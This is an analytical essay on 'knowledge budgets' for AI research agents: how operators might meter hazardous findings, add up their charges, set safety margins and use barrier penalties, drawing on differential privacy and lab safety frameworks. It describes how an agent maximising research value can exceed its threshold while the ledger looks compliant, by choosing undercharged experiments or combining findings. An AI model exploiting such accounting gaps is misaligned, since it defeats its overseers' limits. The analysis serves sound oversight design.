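In practice, companies combine several kinds of evidence and place the model in a broad category. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the second concerns novel weapons. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. That category covers a wide range. If CB-1 were at 40 units in the running example and CB-2 at 80, a model between them could have anywhere from 41 to 79 units.

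An operator whose evaluators can report only these categories can't enforce a limit of 60. Such judgements can support only a limit of 40, and even that fails if the agent crosses the line in one large step before the next evaluation.

Reflection AI's framework uses a relative standard. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threats already present from comparable open models. Beam scored above the human reference figure on all four of the report's knowledge tests, but so did other open models. A relative standard makes sense for a release decision, because withholding Beam would not take the knowledge away from anyone who can download another open model.

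Judging each release only by how much it adds would be a poor rule for a knowledge budget. Several releases in a row could each add too little to exceed "Limited" and still cross the threshold together. The same can happen with research steps when a reviewer judges each one separately.

Expert opinion fills many of the gaps because it can cover open-ended work that no multiple-choice test can reach. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio's own specialists in virology and molecular biology worked with OpenAI's model. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human input. But "meaningful" is not a quantity, so two such assessments can't show whether an agent used 10 or 30 units of its budget in the time between them. All these judgements also describe a model before release, whereas a research agent keeps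 accumulating findings afterwards.

### The reading that a budget needs

A knowledge budget requires measuring the agent's progress after every step, in a unit that means the same thing throughout and has a known relation to the capability threshold. None of the four measures meets all three requirements.

| Measure | Reading after each step | Constant unit | Relation to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
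| Question tests | Yes | No, a rise from 50% to 60% may take more or less than one from 40% to 50% | Unknown |
| Uplift trials | No, they take hours to weeks and many people | Success rates, or steps of unequal difficulty | Direct, but only for the task tested |
| Information gained | Yes, for questions with known answers | Bits, which vary in importance | Unknown |
| Remaining work | Only as an estimate | Days of work, for a given actor and set of tools | Direct, since it reaches zero at the threshold |

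It would probably work best for experts to set each charge in days of work saved, and for the operator to test the agent periodically with questions. If the agent suddenly answers many more hazardous questions than expected from its recent charges, the charges were too low. A steady score would be weaker evidence that the charges were right, because the agent may have learned something the test doesn't cover.

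Even charges that are right on average can fail once an agent uses them to choose its work. Suppose the agent can choose from many equally valuable experiments, each of which really adds 6 units to its stock, and the experts' charges for them range from 4 to 8 and average 6. An agent that wants the most research for its budget will pick the experiments with a charge of 4. It can do 15 of them by the time the ledger reaches 60, which brings its stock to 90, 10 past the threshold. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the charges are wrong and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An operator who allows only for the average error in the charges will therefore leave too small a margin.

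## How should separate findings be added up?

Even if experts set every charge correctly, the ledger's total can be wrong, because adding the charges treats each finding as if the agent knew nothing else. Some findings are worth more together than apart, and others largely repeat what the agent already knows.

### Findings that complete one another

Suppose each finding adds 2 units to the stock by itself, and every pair of findings adds another 0.1 because the agent can combine them. The operator charges 2 per finding and nothing for the pairs. Since n findings form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the true stock is

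K = 2n + 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2

| Findings | Pairs | Ledger | True stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 40 | 59 |
| 25 | 300 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 435 | 60 | 103.5 |

After 25 findings the ledger shows 50, which leaves 10 units of slack, but the stock has already reached the threshold of 80. The findings account for 50 units and the 300 pairs they form account for the other 30. Each charge of 2 was right for a finding taken alone, but the 25th finding could also combine with the 24 others, so it added 4.4.

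Larger combinations make the error worse. The same 25 findings form 2,300 groups of three, and if each group added 0.01, the stock would be 103 instead of 80.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) works through an extreme case in which the parts are hazardous only in combination. In Spera's model, some capabilities appear only when several others are present. If one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden capability needs both, a reviewer who checks each agent separately will pass them both, even though together they can reach the forbidden capability. The proof is deliberately simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

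Spera also examined 900 records of software agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary computing tasks, and Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method, so the figure is only a rough guide to research. Still, it suggests that an operator shouldn't treat such combinations as rare.

Spera's remedy is to list the smallest dangerous combinations and check whether the agents' joint capabilities include any of them. This catches only combinations that somebody already knows about, and in 1985 such a list would not have included fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

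### Findings that overlap

Addition can also overstate the agent's stock. Suppose that every pair of findings overlaps by 0.05 units instead of adding 0.1. After 30 findings, the ledger total is 60 and the agent has to stop, although its stock is only 38.25.

The clearest case is an agent that runs the same experiment ten times, with a charge of 2 each time. It uses 20 units of its budget and ends up with a stock barely above 2. Researchers repeat experiments to find out whether a result is true, but under this ledger, an agent that maximises research value would rather spend its budget on new results than check the ones it has.

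If findings only overlapped, addition would waste research but would be safe, because the ledger would never understate the stock. Real research also contains findings that complete one another, and for these the ledger does understate it. We shouldn't expect the two errors to cancel, because the agent chooses what to study. In the running example, 30 overlapping findings have a research value of 371. For the same charge per finding, 29 findings that complete one another have a value of almost 600, the highest possible, so the agent will choose those. It then stops with 58 on the ledger and a true stock of 98.6. It leaves the last 2 units unspent only because a 30th finding would slightly reduce the value of the research. An operator who looked at the ledger would see a little unspent budget and no sign that the agent was far past the threshold.

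Both errors disappear if the operator charges each finding for what it adds to the agent's existing stock:

cₙ = Kₙ − Kₙ₋₁

These charges always add up to the true stock. The 25th finding now has a charge of 4.4, and an exact repeat has a charge close to zero. The same finding can have different charges for two agents, or for one agent in March and in June. But someone has to compare each new finding with everything the agent already knows. Occasional tests of the stock could show when these comparisons have missed something, but only after the agent has learned it.

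### How privacy accounts add up

The most developed theory of how to keep a running total comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee of privacy for people whose records are in a database. When an analyst asks a question about the data, the system adds enough random noise to the answer that removing any one person's record would change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10.5%, so the answer reveals very little about whether a particular person is in the database.

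Many answers together can reveal much more, so the system keeps an account. The privacy loss from one answer is

loss = log(probability of the answer with the record / probability without it)

The probabilities of successive answers multiply, so their logarithms add. If the loss from each answer is at most its ε, the total loss is at most the sum of the ε values. Adding the ε values is therefore safe for privacy, though it may overestimate the loss.

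The true loss is usually well below the sum. The noise makes some answers raise the apparent likelihood that the person is present and others lower it, so they partly cancel. A result called advanced composition uses this to give a tighter total. For 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 each, the plain sum is 10, but advanced composition gives about 5.8 if we allow a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

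### Filters and odometers

These results originally required the analyst to decide in advance how many questions to ask and how much privacy each could use. Researchers rarely work that way, because what they find determines what they do next. To cover this case, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, defined two instruments:

- A **filter** starts with a preset budget. Before each analysis it either lets the analyst continue or stops the work, so that the loss has only a small, preset chance of passing the budget.
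- An **odometer** needs no budget. After each analysis it reports a number that the loss so far does not exceed, again with a small chance of error.

The operator of a knowledge budget needs a filter to block any step that would exceed the limit, and would like an odometer to show how close the agent is to that limit.

A plain sum can serve as both filter and odometer. Rogers and colleagues proved that it remains valid even when the analyst chooses each question, and its ε, based on earlier answers. Advanced composition gives a tighter total, but an analyst who chooses ε values this way can't simply put them into its formula afterward. They also give a filter that matches advanced composition up to a constant factor, and prove that in some cases no odometer can do as well.

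The reason is that an analyst who can stop at any time can take advantage of luck. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times has a 2.8% chance of finishing with at least 20 more heads than tails, but a 4.6% chance of being 20 heads ahead at some point along the way, and someone free to stop can stop then. In their proof, Rogers and colleagues use an analyst who keeps asking questions with the same small ε and stops once the privacy loss is unusually high. An odometer has to be right at every moment, including that one, so it must report a higher number, whereas a filter only has to protect one budget chosen in advance.

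The difference is small in practice. Rogers and colleagues' odometer is worse by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of people in the database. The unavoidable gap disappears when the permitted chance of failure is much smaller than one divided by that number, as it usually is.

Later work closed most of the remaining gap. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) measures privacy loss by Rényi divergence instead, for which plain sums give a tight filter even when each charge depends on earlier results. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) constructs filters that match advanced composition, including the constants. An analyst with a preset budget of 5.8 can therefore still ask roughly 100 questions, each with an ε of 0.1, without planning them all in advance. Some odometers are built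 from filters. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes running several filters with different budgets at once and reporting the lowest budget not yet exceeded. The spacing between the budgets limits the precision of the reading.

Some natural rules still fail. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) studies a more detailed account, which records a curve for each analysis instead of a single number. The curve shows how well an attacker could tell whether a person's record is in the data, for every rate of false alarms. The obvious filter combines the curves of the analyses actually run and stops when the result exceeds the budget. This fails if the analyst can choose between two next steps whose curves cross, meaning that each reveals more than the other in some circumstances. By choosing whichever step best suits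 the first answer, the analyst can learn more than the budget allows, even though both possible sequences appear to be within it. A research agent chooses its experiments in much the same way, so an account that records only the path taken could miss what the agent gained by choosing.

The information available to whoever keeps the account also matters. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, compare accounts based on the plan alone, on the analyses actually run, and on the results as well. They prove that each increase in information can permit arbitrarily more work under the same guarantee. However, some natural stopping rules that use the results break the guarantee, because the stopping point then depends on the data.

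A knowledge ledger could leak information in a similar way. Suppose the operator usually charges 2 for a certain kind of experiment, but quotes 15 for one because its result would complete something the agent already has. The agent can infer from the quote that the result fits its existing findings, which may be much of what it would have learned from the experiment.

### Why the privacy theorems do not carry over

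Differential privacy has a composition rule because each charge limits what an answer can reveal, whatever the earlier answers were. An ε of 0.1 therefore already covers every way the new answer might combine with them. The charge of 2 in the 25-finding example isn't guaranteed to cover such combinations, because experts set it by looking at the finding alone.

The charge Kₙ − Kₙ₋₁ is more like privacy loss, since it also depends on what came before and adds up exactly. But nobody can prove an upper bound on it. A privacy system adds noise to limit how much an answer can reveal, and the designer can calculate how much noise is enough. An operator who lets an agent run an experiment on a protein doesn't control how informative the result will be, and has no theorem about how it will combine with forty earlier findings.

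Advanced composition, a formula from differential privacy, is a particularly bad model for a knowledge ledger. It lets total privacy loss grow more slowly than the sum of the individual losses because random losses cancel, but findings that complete one another make the agent's stock of knowledge grow faster than the sum. If an operator used the formula to give the agent more room in its budget, the ledger would understate the danger even more than simple addition does.

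One practice that does transfer is Feldman and Zrnic's use of a separate account for each person in the database. They do this because an analysis that reveals something about one person may reveal almost nothing about another. An operator that forbids several capabilities could likewise keep an account for each, so that a finding about viruses would use up little or none of the budget for chemical weapons. Separate accounts are only safe when the findings in one don't help with the capability in another.

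### Budgets shared among agents

If a laboratory runs many agents, the total depends on what all of them do. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a shared account for groups of agents whose actions cannot be fully undone, such as making payments or deleting data. Each action has a charge based on the loss likely to remain after any refund or repair. The system refuses an action if the account of the agent, its project or the whole organisation has too little left to cover the charge.

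Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the organisation was willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. When the system checked purchases only against each agent's own limits, it approved them all, and the group exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 200 agents the factor was 9.7, and with 1,000 it was 48. The shared ledger kept every run within the limit, and the actual loss stayed near 0.48 times the limit whatever the size of the group.

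The multiples are almost exactly proportional to the number of agents because, by design, each agent proposes purchases at a fixed rate and the group's limit stays the same. The factor of 48 therefore describes this group of a thousand buyers and isn't a forecast for research agents.

The way the ledger charged for purchases also explains the 0.48. It charged 52% of each purchase's value, a loss that only one purchase in twenty would exceed, but the average loss was 25%. A full ledger therefore corresponded to about half the permitted loss. The agents did not seek out underpriced purchases. If they had, the actual loss could have come much closer to the limit or exceeded it.

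The check had to come before the action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a rule that let purchases proceed and stopped all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit. The group's loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were visible instantly, and at 2.2 times when they took fifty time steps to appear. A group of research agents would do no better under such a rule, since none of them can give back what it has learned.

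The simulation's most important failure is the same one seen in the 25 findings. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set charges that were correct when purchases were independent, then let the price alert also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%. The ledger still showed the group within its limit, but the actual loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the system detected the alert almost at once. When detection took five time steps of a fifty-step alert, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit. The paper leaves the pricing of dependent actions as the main open problem.

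A knowledge budget needs a shared ledger, and that ledger must also count how findings combine. Suppose two agents each make 15 findings that complete one another as before. Each has a stock of 40.5, well below the limit of 60. If they pool their notes, their 30 findings make a joint stock of 103.5. Separate ledgers would miss this excess even if both were exact, because they leave out the 225 pairs that combine one agent's finding with the other's. A shared ledger that only added up charges of 2 would also miss it, because its total would be 60, which is within the limit.

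Two agents that learn the same fact add it to their joint knowledge only once, so a shared ledger should count it once. Shared spending also differs in this way, because two purchases of the same goods count twice. Separate budgets make sense only if the agents can't reach each other's findings through common notes, published papers or later training on each other's logs.

### A cautious charging rule and its cost

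A cautious operator would try to make knowledge charges safe to add in the same way that privacy charges are. Each charge would be the most that a finding could plausibly add to the combined knowledge of all the agents that might use it, given everything they already have. If experts didn't know whether two findings combine, the operator would assume that they do. If a finding might repeat an earlier one, the operator would reduce the charge only after someone had shown the overlap. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler apply a similar principle to unfamiliar actions, giving each one the highest charge of any category it might belong to.

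The simulated purchases support setting charges too high rather than too low. With charges at half their proper level, the group exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show it. Charges at four times the proper level did not endanger the limit, but only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. That error is easier to notice, because researchers who can't get their work done will soon tell the operator.

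In the running example, suppose experts can say only that each pair of findings adds between 0 and 0.2 units. The cautious operator counts 0.2 against the budget for every pair, twice the true figure of 0.1.

| Charging rule | Findings made | Ledger | True stock | Research value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per finding | 29 | 58 | 98.6 | 600 |
| Exact, 0.1 per pair | 20 | 59 | 59 | 499 |
| Cautious, 0.2 per pair | 16 | 56 | 44 | 412 |

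Under the cautious rule, the agent gets 4 fewer findings and about 17% less research value than it would with exact charges. The first finding has a charge of 2 units and the sixteenth a charge of 5. A seventeenth would need 5.2 units, but only 4 remain, so the agent has to stop.

The cautious rule loses more research value if the experts are wrong about the kind of interaction. Suppose the findings actually overlap by 0.05 per pair, so the danger the rule guards against doesn't exist. The rule still stops the agent after 16 findings, with a stock of 26 and a research value of 271. Exact charges would let the agent continue to 40 findings, where the value is 391 and another finding would add nothing. The cautious rule therefore gives up almost a third of the value the agent could have reached.

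Better evidence can recover some of this loss. If the operator can show that the findings fall into two equal groups, and that no finding in one combines with any in the other, the cautious charge for pairs applies only within each group. The agent can then make 20 findings instead of 16. In the purchasing simulation, charges that distinguished refundable purchases from final ones let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap that treated all purchases alike. But showing that two groups of findings never combine is harder than reading a purchase's refund terms, because the operator has to rule out connections nobody has thought of yet.

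## What does a safety margin below the threshold buy?

A margin is the gap an operator leaves between the threshold and the limit, such as the 20 units between the threshold of 80 and the limit of 60 in the running example. A wider margin lowers the limit, so the agent stops sooner, but it still has no reason to stop before reaching the new limit.

| Limit | Margin | Stock the agent chooses | Research value | Shadow price |
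|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 576 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 504 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | 450 | 6.0 |

A margin of m units reduces research value by 2.4m + 0.06m². The first 10 units reduce it by 30 and the next 10 by 42.

A stricter limit has a higher shadow price, so the agent also gains more from any mistake in its favour. If the operator undercounts the agent's total by 5 units, the agent gains 10.5 in research value under a limit of 80 and 28.5 under a limit of 50. An ideal maximiser would take either gain if it took no effort. But if undercounted projects take effort to find, the stricter limit justifies almost three times as much effort.

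### What a margin has to cover

A margin protects against a ledger that understates the stock, a step that reveals more than the operator estimated, and a threshold that falls after the agent has spent its budget.

Suppose the ledger never understates the stock by more than 5 units, no step overshoots its estimate by more than 6, and the threshold never falls by more than 8 while the knowledge exists. These allowances add up to 19, so a limit of 60 leaves one unit to spare. An operator who refuses every step whose worst case would exceed the limit, as Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget requires, can drop the allowance for overshoot and raise the limit to 66.

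Adding the allowances assumes that every error reaches its full allowance at once. Engineers often assume that independent errors partly cancel, so they take the square root of the sum of the squared allowances, which is about 11 here. That would permit a limit of 68 and raise the research value from 504 to about 539. But this method requires the errors to be unrelated to the agent's choices, and a research agent under a budget chooses its projects partly by their charges.

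### The optimiser's curse

In an earlier example, an agent that could always find the most underestimated experiments reached 90 units while its ledger showed 60. The same problem arises with much less choice. Suppose projects come in pairs of equal research value. Each project truly adds 10 units, but the operator measures it as 8 or 12 with equal chance, so the measurements are right on average. From each pair, the agent does only the project with the lower measurement.

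Both projects measure 12 in a quarter of the pairs. In the rest, at least one measures 8. The average charge is therefore

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 9

Every 9 units on the ledger stand for 10 units of knowledge, so a ledger at 60 stands for about 66.7. With more projects to choose from, the gap widens:

| Projects to choose from | Average charge | True stock when the ledger reads 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
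| 2 | 9 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 70.6 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 75.0 |

Ordinary error bars don't account for an agent that favors projects that measure low. Suppose the projects are smaller, so that each truly adds 1 unit but measures 0.8 or 1.2. If the agent picked 60 of them at random, most of the errors would cancel, and the true stock would usually be within about 3 units of the ledger. If the agent instead picks the project with the lower measurement from each pair, the true stock is still near 66.7 when the ledger reaches 60, so a margin of 3 would be less than half of what the operator needs.

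Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. A knowledge ledger has the same problem in reverse, because the agent looks for low charges.

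The effect weakens when the options differ in true value, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulations. If one project in each pair is far more valuable than the other, the agent will take it whatever the charges are, and the average charge returns to 10.

The operator can also measure the chosen project a second time and enter only the new reading. The agent chose the project using the old reading, so the new one is again right on average. This works only if the agent has to go through with the project, because if it can back out when the second reading is high, it is choosing on that reading too. Repeated measurement doesn't help when the experts undervalue a whole class of experiments, because they will make the same mistake each time.

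Without such a check, the margin has to cover the largest error per unit instead of the average one. Here the true charge can be a quarter more than the measured one, so a measured stock at the limit of 60 can be a true stock of 75. That error can use up 15 of the 20 units of margin, leaving only 5 for findings that combine or a threshold that falls.

### Training against a stricter limit

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a similar margin, which they call "constraint tightening". They train the agent against a stricter limit than the real one, so a policy that slightly overshoots the training limit can still meet the real one. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, CPPO-PID finished the CarButton task with a cost of 32.7 against a limit of 25. If it always overshot by the same proportion, it would need a training limit of about 19 to keep its cost to 25.

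*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a safety margin for agents that see only part of their situation and act on a short history of observations. If a simplified model based on that history gets the cost wrong by at most δ, subtracting δ from the real limit ensures that every policy that meets the lower limit in the model also meets the real one. With a real limit of 25 and a δ of 3, the training limit is 22. A designer who sets it at 24 to get more reward risks exceeding the real limit by up to 2. A longer history makes δ smaller, so the designer can use a narrower margin and give up less reward.

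A margin covers only the errors its designer allowed for. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) describes tests of a margin that allows for the limited number of samples, with a cost limit of 25. With one method of estimating cost, the margin kept the policy within the limit at every scale tested. With another, the policy still exceeded the limit in several configurations, because that method relies on a learned cost predictor whose errors the margin doesn't cover.

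Some designs vary the margin. The method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens the limit more the further a monitored ratio rises above 1. Its guarantee assumes that the system can rank possible actions by risk within a bounded error. That assumption is least likely to hold when the agent can gain from errors in the ranking.

The reward lost to a safety margin varies widely. In the PPOSaute experiments described earlier, cutting the limit on Ant from 25 to 5 reduced the return by only 7 points out of about 2,700. If the real limit were 25, the stricter training would leave 21 units of room for almost no loss of reward. But *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports that when the limit is zero, existing methods can have difficulty achieving high safety without losing a lot of performance. Research on dangerous subjects may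 be closer to that case. In the running example, cutting the limit by the same four fifths, from 80 to 16, would reduce the research value from 576 to 177, because the value comes from the knowledge that the limit restricts.

### Buffers in laboratory policies

AI companies set capability thresholds for their models and test how close each model has come, though they don't cap what an agent learns. The clearest numerical margin was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) designed its tests to trigger at a lower capability than the one it was worried about. It measured the distance in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic intended the buffer to be a factor of 6, with a test after every fourfold increase.

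A model that only just avoided the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, reaching two thirds of the dangerous level. That would leave a factor of 1.5 for training that continued while the tests ran. Anthropic expected the scheme to produce models that "just barely pass the test" and are slightly below the real threshold. This is much the same outcome as in the boundary theorem, but for a company instead of an agent.

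Anthropic dropped the number after about a year. In October 2024 it substituted a general requirement to show that models are far enough from the thresholds, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise buffer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no numerical buffer either. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and thinks earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

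Anthropic's recent experience with that threshold shows how wide a safety margin might have to be. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express, so the true figure could be on either side of 2. If the interval's width stayed proportional to the estimate, the estimate would have to be below about 1.4 for the whole interval to fall under 2.

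People who looked at the evidence reached different answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the automated-research threshold, and called that judgement uncertain. The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expects from future models.

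Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. An alert threshold is supposed to trip when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The right distance between the two therefore depends on how fast models improve between assessments, and Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. The April version also added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

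OpenAI gets some of its safety margin by acting before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached High.

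Reaching one of these thresholds doesn't necessarily stop the work. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If a company can release a dangerous model behind safeguards, a margin gives it time to prepare them. But the operator of a knowledge budget intends never to cross the threshold, so the margin has to stay wide enough for as long as the knowledge lasts.

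### Will the margin last?

Anyone who wants more research can try to negotiate for the margin, because the operator believes those 20 units are below the danger level. The wider the margin, the more each extra unit is worth to them.

Anthropic's record gives this worry some support. Besides dropping the buffer, the company extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six in 2024. In February 2026 it replaced its unconditional commitment to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. For example, if it had a clear lead, it would delay a highly capable model until it lost that lead. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,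 as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* points out.

These changes don't prove that pressure reduced the margins. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent tests had crowded out better ones. The critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts six months for now, but not once models are closer to being dangerous. Its author also accused Anthropic of treating a threshold in the original policy as only a "yellow line" when it reported on Claude 3 Opus. A reply on the company's behalf called this a difference in terminology. Such disputes are likely whenever a policy has both a warning line and a danger line, and people can disagree about which one a model has crossed.

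Companies have also delayed or held back models to keep a safety margin. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, yet still declared it met in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard, and that its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. These cases are recent, and companies under close public scrutiny may behave differently from a laboratory running agents in private.

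A safety margin can shrink even when nobody is trying to shrink it. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold, and Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar step for tests that proved too cautious. Changing a bad test is reasonable, but under a knowledge limit, honest errors in these reviews can only move the agent toward knowing more.

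Suppose the true threshold stays at 80, and each yearly review estimates it at 70 or 90 with equal chance. The operator always sets the limit 20 below the latest estimate, and the agent starts with 60 units. If the estimate is 90, the limit rises to 70 and the agent spends the extra 10 units. If the estimate is 70, the limit falls to 50, but the agent can't give back any units it already has. After three reviews, there is a 7 in 8 chance that the agent holds 70 units, which leaves only half the margin, even though the reviews were right on average.

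Requiring two high estimates in a row before raising the limit would reduce that chance to 3 in 8. The operator could also never raise the limit, which would prevent the problem but make an overcautious first estimate permanent. If the true threshold were 100, an agent held at 60 would produce 72 less research value than one allowed to reach 80, a limit that would still keep the same margin of 20.

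## Do penalties for approaching the limit keep the agent away?

A penalty that rises as the budget runs out gives the agent a reason to stop early, whereas a fixed margin only changes where it stops. In the running example, such a penalty can make the agent stop with about 8 of its 60 units unspent. But the unspent amount shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the value of research, and most algorithms that use these penalties are designed to eliminate it.

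### The logarithmic barrier

A barrier penalty is a deduction from the agent's reward that grows without bound as the slack goes to zero. The usual choice is a logarithm. The agent then maximises

R(K) + μ ln(B − K)

where ln is the natural logarithm and μ is a positive number that sets the barrier's strength. As K approaches B, the second term falls towards minus infinity, so no finite research value can justify spending the whole budget.

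The agent stops when a little more knowledge would gain as much research value as it loses to the barrier. Research value rises at the rate R′(K), and the barrier term falls at the rate μ/(B − K), so at the stopping point

R′(K) = μ / (B − K), or slack = μ / R′(K)

The barrier therefore imposes a penalty per unit that rises as the budget runs out. With μ = 48, the penalty per unit is 0.8 when the slack is 60, 4.8 when it is 10 and 48 when it is 1.

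In the running example, R′(K) is 12 − 0.12K. If s is the slack, K is 60 − s, and the condition becomes

s(4.8 + 0.12s) = 48

The positive solution is about 8.3. The agent stops at 51.7, where its research value is 460, compared with 504 at the limit.

A barrier helps most when the last units of the budget add almost no research value. In the earlier case where each unit beyond 55 adds only 0.001, an agent with a plain limit still goes to 60. Even a very weak barrier, with μ = 0.1, puts a penalty of 0.02 on the next unit at 55, so the agent stops there.

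### When research becomes more valuable

If each unit of knowledge becomes ten times as valuable and the operator leaves μ at 48, the agent goes much closer to the limit before the barrier's penalty for another unit matches the gain from it.

| Research value multiplied by | Slack | Final stock | Research value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 59.9 | 47.9 |

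The agent never gives up more than 48, the value of μ. That is a large sacrifice when the research is worth 504 but a trivial one when it is worth 50,400.

The logarithmic penalty is infinite only at the limit and rises very slowly on the way there. Each halving of the slack adds 48 × ln 2, or about 33, to the penalty. A project worth 1,000 could justify halving the slack 30 times, shrinking it from 10 units to about a hundred-millionth of a unit.

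With a steeper barrier, the slack shrinks more slowly as research becomes more valuable. If the penalty is 400 divided by the slack, the agent also starts with a slack of 8.3, but a tenfold rise in value cuts it only to 2.8 and a hundredfold rise to 0.9. No fixed barrier can guarantee a minimum slack, though, because the penalty at any positive slack is finite and valuable enough research will outweigh it. A more capable agent may well get more value from each unit of knowledge, and it would then stop closer to the limit than the agent it replaced.

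### Algorithms that weaken the barrier on purpose

Mathematicians developed barriers to find the best permitted solution, which often lies on the limit. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) sets out the general scheme, in which a program solves the problem with a barrier, then repeatedly reduces the barrier's weight and solves it again. Under the theorem's conditions, the solutions approach those of the original problem, which has no barrier. In the running example, reducing the weight μ from 48 to 4.8 and then 0.48 gives slacks of 8.3, 0.98 and 0.10. These match the table because slack depends only on the ratio of μ to research value, so raising research value with a fixed barrier has the same effect on slack as reducing μ.

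Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) applied this idea to constrained reinforcement learning in *IPO*. Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds a logarithmic barrier with weight 1/t to an ordinary training objective. They prove that the result falls short of the constrained optimum by at most m/t, where m is the number of limits. With one limit, that bound equals μ, which is why the last column of the table never passes 48. The proof assumes that any point where the gradient is zero is a true optimum, which holds in the running example but not for neural networks in general.

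Liu and colleagues treat the shortfall as an approximation error. They report that a larger t brings higher reward and higher cost, and suggest searching for the value that gets the most reward within the limit. They usually start with t equal to the highest total reward in the task. That reward is 600 in the running example, so applying the rule literally gives a μ of 1/600 and a slack of about 0.0003. If research became ten times as valuable, the rule would also make μ ten times smaller, so the slack would shrink by a factor of about 100.

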